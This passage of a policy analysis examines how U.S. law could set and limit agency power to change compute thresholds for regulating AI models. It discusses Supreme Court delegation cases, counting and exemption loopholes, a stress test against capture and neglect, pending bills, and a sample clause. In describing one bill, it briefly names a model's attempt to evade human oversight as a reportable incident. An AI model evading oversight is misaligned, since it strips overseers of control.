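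The statute in *Consumers' Research* told the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount for its subsidy programs. The challengers wanted a stricter test for laws that raise money, under which Congress had to set a rate or a cap. Kagan, writing for six justices, rejected this. Under their test, she wrote, Congress could let the FCC collect any amount up to $5 trillion, but couldn't use words that limited it far more tightly. The word "sufficient" already set both a floor and a ceiling, because the FCC could collect neither less nor more than the programs needed.

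The majority also approved Congress's decision to let the set of subsidized services change with technology, because the criteria for choosing them stayed the same. A compute threshold that changes while its purpose stays fixed is similar.

Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, would have struck the scheme down. He thought a domestic tax usually needs a rate set by Congress, though a cap might sometimes be enough. He argued that even an absurdly high cap would be useful, because voters would know which members of Congress to blame for it. He contrasted the FCC's power with the tariff in *J. W. Hampton*, which "could move only within numerically defined bounds" and only if the President found certain facts.

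Gorsuch was writing about taxes and didn't argue that every regulatory threshold needs a numerical limit. Still, a compute clause with a floor, a ceiling and required findings would closely resemble the tariff power he distinguished, so it should be safer if the Court tightens the doctrine. In June 2026, the Court declined to hear a refrigerant company's challenge to the EPA's power to allocate production and consumption of certain chemicals, as Clark (2026) reports in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority*. The refusal sets no precedent, but it left in place a 2025 appeals court decision for the EPA. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026) notes that a ruling for the company could have revived the doctrine.

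Under current law, a floor and a ceiling are helpful but not required, and without a stated purpose they have the same defect as the $5 trillion cap. The Court also requires more guidance when an agency's decisions affect the whole economy than when they settle a narrow technical point, so a threshold that triggers permits needs a more precise purpose statement than one that triggers reports.

### Clear authority for major questions

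A court may read a delegation narrowly even when it is constitutional. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. The threshold for a large AI permit system could well be such a matter.

The latest major test of the major questions doctrine was *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency law allowing the President to "regulate" imports didn't let him impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority, including Chief Justice John Roberts, relied on the doctrine. The other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

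Numerical limits mattered indirectly in Roberts's reasoning. He observed that when Congress had delegated tariff powers before, it had done so "in explicit terms, and subject to strict limits," such as the 15% cap and 150-day limit. The emergency law contained neither tariff language nor limits, which suggested that Congress hadn't meant to grant the power. A floor and a ceiling would help a compute clause for the same reason, because they would be strong evidence that Congress meant to let the agency move the threshold.

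The doctrine is a bigger threat when an agency does something the clause doesn't mention. *Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical permit law that lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" for coverage. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then someone invents a kind of AI that needs little compute, so the department adds a test based on capabilities. A skeptical court might hold that Congress hadn't clearly authorized the new test. If Congress wants the agency to be able to use capability tests, it should name them in the law.

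An agency also should not count on national security to excuse vague wording. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Consumers' Research* that the Court had never applied the major questions doctrine in that field. But Roberts refused in his opinion to make an exception for emergencies, or for tariffs because they affect foreign relations. A reporting duty for American developers would look at least as domestic as a tariff.

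### Changing what counts

An agency could get around a floor by redefining training compute. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^24 operations to distill a small model from one trained with 3 × 10^26. The small model is below a floor of 10^25. If the agency counts the larger model's training compute toward the small model's total, that total rises about 150-fold, and the law covers the small model without any change to the threshold.

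Arnold and Bernardo suggest that paperwork rules can treat several similar models as one, but that rules meant to prevent a particular harm may have to cover distilled models too. Congress should decide whether to cover them. If the statute doesn't say whether the larger model's compute counts, a court may settle the question after *Loper Bright*, and the agency may then be unable to change the answer when training methods change.

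Freezing every detail would be a mistake, because someone has to decide how to count a failed run or a new number format. The statute can fix the categories and leave the measurement to the agency:

> (h) Training compute means all operations used to set or change a model's weights, including pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It does not include operations used to train another model or to generate data. The Agency may make rules for measuring training compute but may not add or remove a category. If a measurement rule would change whether this Act covers any existing model, every limit on changing the threshold applies to that rule.

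A legislature that wants to count synthetic data or distillation can move them to the first sentence. Either way, the last sentence prevents the agency from using a technical rule to avoid the floor, the ceiling or the wait.

Outside standards create a similar loophole. Van Arsdale and Frazier explain that an agency's rule must name a particular version of a standard, whereas Congress can pass a statute that adopts future versions too, as it did when it defined "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia. If a compute statute adopted all future versions of an industry counting standard, the industry could exempt models from the law by revising the standard. Congress should let the agency adopt only a named version, subject to subsection (h).

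### Exempting models instead

An agency can use a general power to exempt to undo a ceiling, as the SEC tried to do with the Form 13F threshold. Courts may block this. In 2023 the Supreme Court held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules didn't let the government cancel $430 billion in loans. But it is easier to rule out large exemptions in the statute than to fight them in court for years.

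Banning exemptions completely would force regulators to rely too much on changing the threshold. Arnold and Bernardo point out that raising a threshold is often a poor way to relieve a particular group, and that an exemption can release one harmless model without releasing every other model of its size. They suggest that a model might qualify if it has fallen out of use, or if it hasn't materially contributed to a specific risk after months of deployment.

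The second test is weak for rare disasters. If a model has a 5% chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, it has a 97.5% chance of getting through its first six months without one. An agency should therefore ask for test results as well as a clean record:

> (i) The Agency may exempt a named model from a duty for up to one year if it publishes test results showing that the model does not present the risks in subsection (a). The Agency may not exempt a class of models or developers, may not base an exemption on training compute or company size, and may not exempt any model from incident reporting. An exemption ends if the developer substantially modifies the model.

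The agency could still grant fifty exemptions in one day, but it would need evidence for each and would have to renew them every year. It would learn from continued incident reporting if an exemption had been a mistake.

A power to add individual models needs similar limits. If Congress lets the agency designate a dangerous model below the threshold, as the European Commission can, the statute should specify whether that power extends below the floor and require the same kind of published evidence. Otherwise the agency could use designations to regulate the university models that the floor is meant to protect.

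## Testing a draft clause against capture and obsolescence

A drafter can test a threshold clause on paper before anyone enacts it. The test works out where the number would stand after five years of a particular kind of trouble, and compares that with where it should stand:

threshold in force ÷ T*

T* is the compute threshold that best separates dangerous models from harmless ones. If the legal threshold divided by T* is 100, the legal threshold is a hundred times too high and the law misses dangerous models, while a result of 1/100 means it is a hundred times too low and the law covers harmless ones. Nobody can estimate T* precisely, so a legal threshold within a factor of three of T* passes.

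Each case starts with both the threshold and T* at 10^26 operations.

| Case | What happens | T* after five years | What the agency wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Training runs grow, but the larger models are harmless | 10^28 | T* |
| Cheap method | A discovery suddenly makes small models dangerous | 10^24 | T* |
| Capture | Nothing changes, but developers win over the agency | 10^26 | 10^28 |
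| Overreach | Nothing changes, but the agency wants to regulate more models | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| Neglect | Training gets threefold more efficient each year, and neither the agency nor Congress acts | 4 × 10^23 | Nothing |

The test covers six designs. The first fixes the threshold at 10^26. The second is a raise-only power with no ceiling, and the third is a lower-only power with no floor. The fourth lets the agency set the threshold within a band from 10^25 to 10^27. The fifth uses the same band but delays increases by 180 days and reductions by 30. The sixth lets the agency choose any number.

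| Design | Growth | Cheap method | Capture | Overreach | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 100× too low | 100× too high | right | right | 240× too high |
| Raise-only | right | 100× too high | 100× too high | right | 240× too high |
| Lower-only | 100× too low | right | right | 100× too low | 240× too high |
| Band | 10× too low | 10× too high | 10× too high | 10× too low | 240× too high |
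| Band, longer wait for increases | 10× too low | 10× too high | 10× too high after 180 days | 10× too low | 240× too high |
| Free hand | right | right | 100× too high | 100× too low | 240× too high |

A reader can test another draft by finding four numbers in its text: the threshold on the first day, the highest and lowest thresholds the agency could set, and the threshold that applies if the agency never acts. The next step is to check the rules on counting and exemptions, because the lower-only power gets "right" under capture only if the agency can't exempt models by, for example, no longer counting the compute used for reinforcement learning.

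### Why the designs tie

Excluding neglect, the errors in every row add up to four when counted in factors of ten, with "10×" as one and "100×" as two. The band is off by a factor of ten in all four cases, while each of the other designs is exactly right in two cases and off by a factor of a hundred in the other two.

The tie arises because a dishonest agency can use any discretion that a clause gives an honest one. So the choice depends on how likely each case is and how much harm it would do.

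Take one direction at a time, and let x be the room the agency has in that direction, in factors of ten. Let a be the weight (probability times harm) of the case in which the agency needs that room, and b the weight of the case in which it misuses the room. If harm is proportional to the error, the expected harm is

a(2 − x) + bx

The best x is then always an extreme one. The agency should have the full hundredfold room if a is larger and none if b is larger. A limit somewhere in between makes sense only if big errors are disproportionately bad. If harm grows with the square of the error, the best choice is

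x = 2a ÷ (a + b)

That gives tenfold room when the weights are equal, and about thirtyfold when a is three times b.

The harm from unjustified reductions probably grows disproportionately as the threshold falls, which is a good reason to have a floor. On Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026, cutting the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would bring in another 53 models. The next tenfold cut would probably add more than that, and many of those models would belong to universities and small firms, which are least able to handle the paperwork.

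Unjustified increases follow the opposite pattern, because the first tenfold increase causes nearly all the harm. A ceiling of 10^27 operations lets a captured agency exempt every known model, so for now the "10× too high" in the band's capture cell is about as bad as the "100× too high" under a free hand. To keep any known model covered today, a ceiling must be below the 5 × 10^26 operations used in the largest known training run.

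The longer wait makes little difference in the table. If a captured agency raises the threshold on the first day, the increase applies for about four and a half years out of five instead of all five. The wait is useful only if a body such as GAO, a court or a committee with budget power over the agency uses that time.

### How often agencies leave a number alone

All six designs do equally badly under neglect, because a power to change the threshold has no effect until someone uses it. Neglect may be the most likely case. The SEC has never lowered its Form 13F threshold, the Financial Stability Oversight Council appears never to have recommended an increase, and the European Commission hasn't changed its 10^25 threshold.

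Officials moved faster when an industry had a lot to gain, as when they raised the computer export threshold five times. A handful of cases can't establish a rate, and in some of them the thresholds did need to rise. Still, the SEC, the EPA and the Commerce Department all raised coverage thresholds or tried to, and none lowered one in those programs.

When regulators extended coverage, they did it by interpretation, as with the Energy Department's "small" motors and the European Commission's guidelines. A minimum threshold would have prevented neither extension, so a drafter worried about overreach should work as hard on the definitions as on the minimum.

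Congress is no more reliable. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any design that depends on Congress to correct the threshold should produce a tolerable result if Congress does not act.

### Whether large or small firms press harder

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the starting point for most modern work on capture, argued that an industry generally acquires its regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The biggest firms don't always win, though. In Stigler's example of the American oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received the largest quotas relative to their size.

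Later research supports the broader worry about business influence. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 public comments. Agencies tended to shift their final rules toward what business commenters wanted, but not toward what other commenters wanted. That matters for a compute threshold because most people with detailed evidence about large models work for the companies that train them.

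Businesses sometimes want other businesses to stay regulated, though, as when companies defended the low Form 13F threshold. An agency considering an increase might therefore hear from both supporters and opponents.

Large developers may also want a lower threshold so that their rivals have to follow the same rules. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs if it raises competitors' costs more. A lower threshold wouldn't raise costs at all for a company whose models are already covered.

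Suppose compliance costs $5 million per model and, as in the earlier SB 1047 example, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations of computing. Compliance would add less than 1% to the roughly $700 million cost of training a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, but 36% to the roughly $14 million cost of training a rival's model with 10^25. If the threshold fell from 10^26 to just below 10^25, only the rival would pay more, because the larger model was already covered.

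That argument is weaker for a law that requires only a short report, because the burden on the rival is small. Large developers also sell small models, including distilled ones, so a lower threshold could burden them too. They also have more money to lobby for a higher threshold, which would benefit them if their own models were near the current one.

Small firms have the more obvious reason to want the threshold raised, but few are above it yet. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet* observes that under the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan, "basically everyone is either a 'large' or nothing." In the near term, an agency will hear mostly from large developers and from investors in companies that expect to be covered later.

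### What AI companies have asked for

Some public evidence fits the theory that big developers want regulation that also binds their rivals. When governments were preparing for the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI openly favored licenses for powerful frontier models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In September 2026, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, wrote that he was glad "the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation." He wants a law that would require all companies to have independent monitors (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

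None of this amounts to asking for a lower compute threshold. A company might favor regulation because it fears the technology, prefers one federal law to many state laws, or expects a law anyway and wants to help write it.

Other lobbying has aimed to weaken the duties. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes NetChoice, a tech trade group, warning that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. Hashim (2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

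Coverage has drawn less public argument, much of it about sparing small firms. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act, quoted by the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, praised the bill for tying coverage to large research and development spending, so that "smaller innovators" could avoid red tape. That is true only of the heavier duties, because the bill's lowest tier has no spending test. In California, the dispute over SB 53's threshold was about who could change it.

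There is good evidence that AI companies lobby over what the law requires, but much less about which threshold they would choose. Under a law that requires permits, capture could plausibly raise or lower the threshold, so the threshold needs firm upper and lower limits. Under a law that requires only reports, the larger risk is an increase, because an incumbent would gain little from a reduction.

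### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, contains no compute threshold. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to issue rules with "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of covered models would have to report certain events within seven days, such as a theft of model weights or a model's attempt to evade human oversight. A violation could cost up to $2 million, and each day would count as a separate offense.

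This clause leaves the Secretary's discretion unrestricted, so it does well in the cases where compute use grows or new methods need less compute. The Secretary could, for example, use a test of biological weapons knowledge to cover a dangerous model however little compute went into it. Capability tests suit a duty to report incidents because that duty usually arises once a model exists.

The bill does worse under neglect than anything in the table. It defines a covered model as one that the Secretary has designated, so if the Secretary never issues the rules, the law covers nobody. A court could order the Secretary to issue them, but only after a lawsuit. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that covers models above 10^26 operations until the rules take effect.

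The bill doesn't require the Secretary to review the rules after issuing them, and it provides little evidence for a review. Developers report only on covered models, so the Secretary would receive no reports about a dangerous model just below the threshold. The bill exempts the reports from public disclosure and, with exceptions, bars governments from using them to regulate the developer that submitted them. One exception allows their use to prevent risks to national security or public safety. That would probably let the Secretary use them to justify a stricter threshold, but it is less clear that the Secretary could use them to justify a looser one.

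The limits on capture are weak too. The Secretary must give "particular weight" to whether a model is capable of the events the bill lists, and must consult developers and outside experts "as appropriate." But a captured Secretary could choose a test that hardly any model would meet, and no floor, ceiling or notice to Congress would prevent this.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say it would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release, with independent organizations doing the verification. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who is a Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous.

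Hashim and colleagues compare the two bills' duties in some detail but don't give a compute threshold for either or say who could change one. Supporters' descriptions don't help much either. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs saying that the SAFE AI Act is "built to adapt as the technology changes." That could describe either an unrestricted power to change the threshold or a power only to raise it. Jacobs also calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling," which means that states may pass stronger laws and doesn't refer to the lowest threshold an agency may set.

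We can tell from the duties which cells matter most. Under the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, a threshold that is too low can keep harmless products off the market, so overreach does far more harm than under Moran's bill. A low threshold can also give reviewers more models than they can handle. Kumar and Manning's forecasts imply about 23 new models above 10^26 in 2027, and about 40 above 10^25. If the government and its verifiers could handle 25 a year, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would leave about 15 waiting at the end of the year, and a dangerous model might be among them.

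The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about a framework OpenAI proposed, whose requirement to test models before release can be enforced only as far as the testing agency's staff and tools allow. It suggests that the government could do the testing itself with roughly five frontier labs, as there are now. An agency free to set the threshold could change the number of labs that need testing with a single rule, so a permit law needs a floor on the threshold that matches the testing budget.

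Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after enactment. By then, a threshold that was right at enactment would be about 15 times too high if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or 11 times too low if the right threshold rises with training runs that grow fivefold a year. The agency should therefore be able to change the threshold during those 18 months.

The draft contains another, easily missed power over compute. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to adhere to limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models." Compute is the most obvious input, so the center might be able to cap the size of a company's training run, which is a much stronger power than deciding whether the company files a report. Limits on changing the threshold wouldn't restrain this power unless the clause also covered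 it.

The Trump administration's current arrangement would be hard to test. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for developers of "covered frontier models" but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which considers the framework voluntary "in name only." If the criteria stay unpublished, outsiders can't tell when the administration has loosened them.

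### A sample clause

The following clause is for a law that requires model reports and incident notices but not permits. Under such a law, covering too many models does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. The clause therefore allows the threshold to be lowered by a factor of up to 100 but raised by a factor of no more than three.

> (a) Purpose. The threshold shall separate general-purpose models that could materially help a person kill or seriously injure more than 50 people from models that could not.
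>
> (b) Number. The threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute, unless the Agency sets another number by rule.
>
> (c) Limits. The Agency may not set a number above 3 × 10^26 or below 10^24. It may not set a number lower than one-tenth of the number in force twelve months earlier or, in the first year, of the number in subsection (b). For a model trained with 10^25 operations or fewer, the only duty is to report safety incidents.
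>
> (d) Evidence. The Agency may change the number only if it finds, from published evidence, that the new number serves subsection (a) better. The evidence shall include tests of models trained with amounts of compute between the two numbers, where such models exist.
>
> (e) Notice. The Agency shall send each final rule and its evidence to Congress and GAO. An increase takes effect 180 days later and a reduction 30 days later. GAO shall publish an assessment of any increase within 120 days.
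>
> (f) Review. By March 1 of each year, the Agency shall publish a decision, with reasons, on whether the number still serves subsection (a). If it does not, the Agency shall issue a final rule within 180 days. No increase may take effect while a decision is overdue. If two decisions in a row are overdue, any threshold above 3 × 10^25 falls to that number until the Agency publishes a current decision.
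>
> (g) Counting. Training compute means all operations used to set or change a model's weights. It does not include operations used to train another model or to generate data. The Agency may make rules for measuring it. A measurement rule that changes whether this Act covers an existing model must satisfy subsections (d) and (e), and may not cover or exempt a model that no number allowed by subsection (c) would cover or exempt.
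>
> (h) Named models. For up to one year at a time, the Agency may exempt a named model, or cover a named model below the threshold, if published test results show that this serves subsection (a). It may not exempt a class of models or developers, or exempt any model from incident reporting.

The ceiling of 3 × 10^26 keeps the largest known models covered. If larger models prove harmless, it will become too low within a few years. This is deliberate, because developers who want a higher ceiling have the money and motive to bring the question back to Congress, while people at risk from an exempt model may not know it exists.

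The drop to 3 × 10^25 after two overdue decisions gives developers a reason to keep the agency functioning. The lower threshold is a crude guess, but if it is wrong, this clause only requires developers to file reports, and the agency can end the drop by publishing a decision.

### Where the sample clause still fails

The errors in the first four cases add up to four factors of ten, as in every row of the table. The clause can't reduce that total, but it puts most of the error where a mistake does the least harm.

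In the growth case, the threshold ends up 33 times too low. In Epoch AI's highest scenario, 528 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If each report cost $500,000, reporting on all of them would cost $264 million. That money would be wasted if the models are harmless, though it is small compared with the cost of training them. The waste would be much greater if Congress later attached audits or permits to the same threshold without changing the clause.

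An overreaching agency could set the threshold a hundred times too low in a little over a year. It would have to persuade a court that it had evidence, and developers of models at or below 10^25 would still only have to file incident notices. But a university group with a translation model would come under a federal law that Congress wrote without such groups in mind. A legislature that finds this unacceptable can set the floor at 10^25 and accept a bigger gap in the case where a new method needs much less compute.

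In that case, the clause is too slow at first. If T* falls to 10^24 just after enactment, the agency can lower the threshold only to 10^25 in the first year and needs a second rule to reach 10^24. It can cover named models in the meantime, but only those it knows about. If T* falls below 10^24, the agency can never set the threshold low enough. That would happen after two years if efficiency improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. The law would then need a test that doesn't depend on compute.

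Under neglect, the automatic reduction leaves the threshold about 70 times too high instead of 240, which is still a clear failure.

A captured agency can do only limited harm by raising the threshold, since it can rise only threefold. It is easier for the agency to publish a decision every March that 10^26 is still the right number, with plausible reasons, while the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. The automatic reduction never applies, because no decision is overdue, and after five years the threshold is 240 times too high. Anyone challenging these decisions would have to prove in court that the agency's reasons were bad, using test results from models that the law doesn't require anyone to test.
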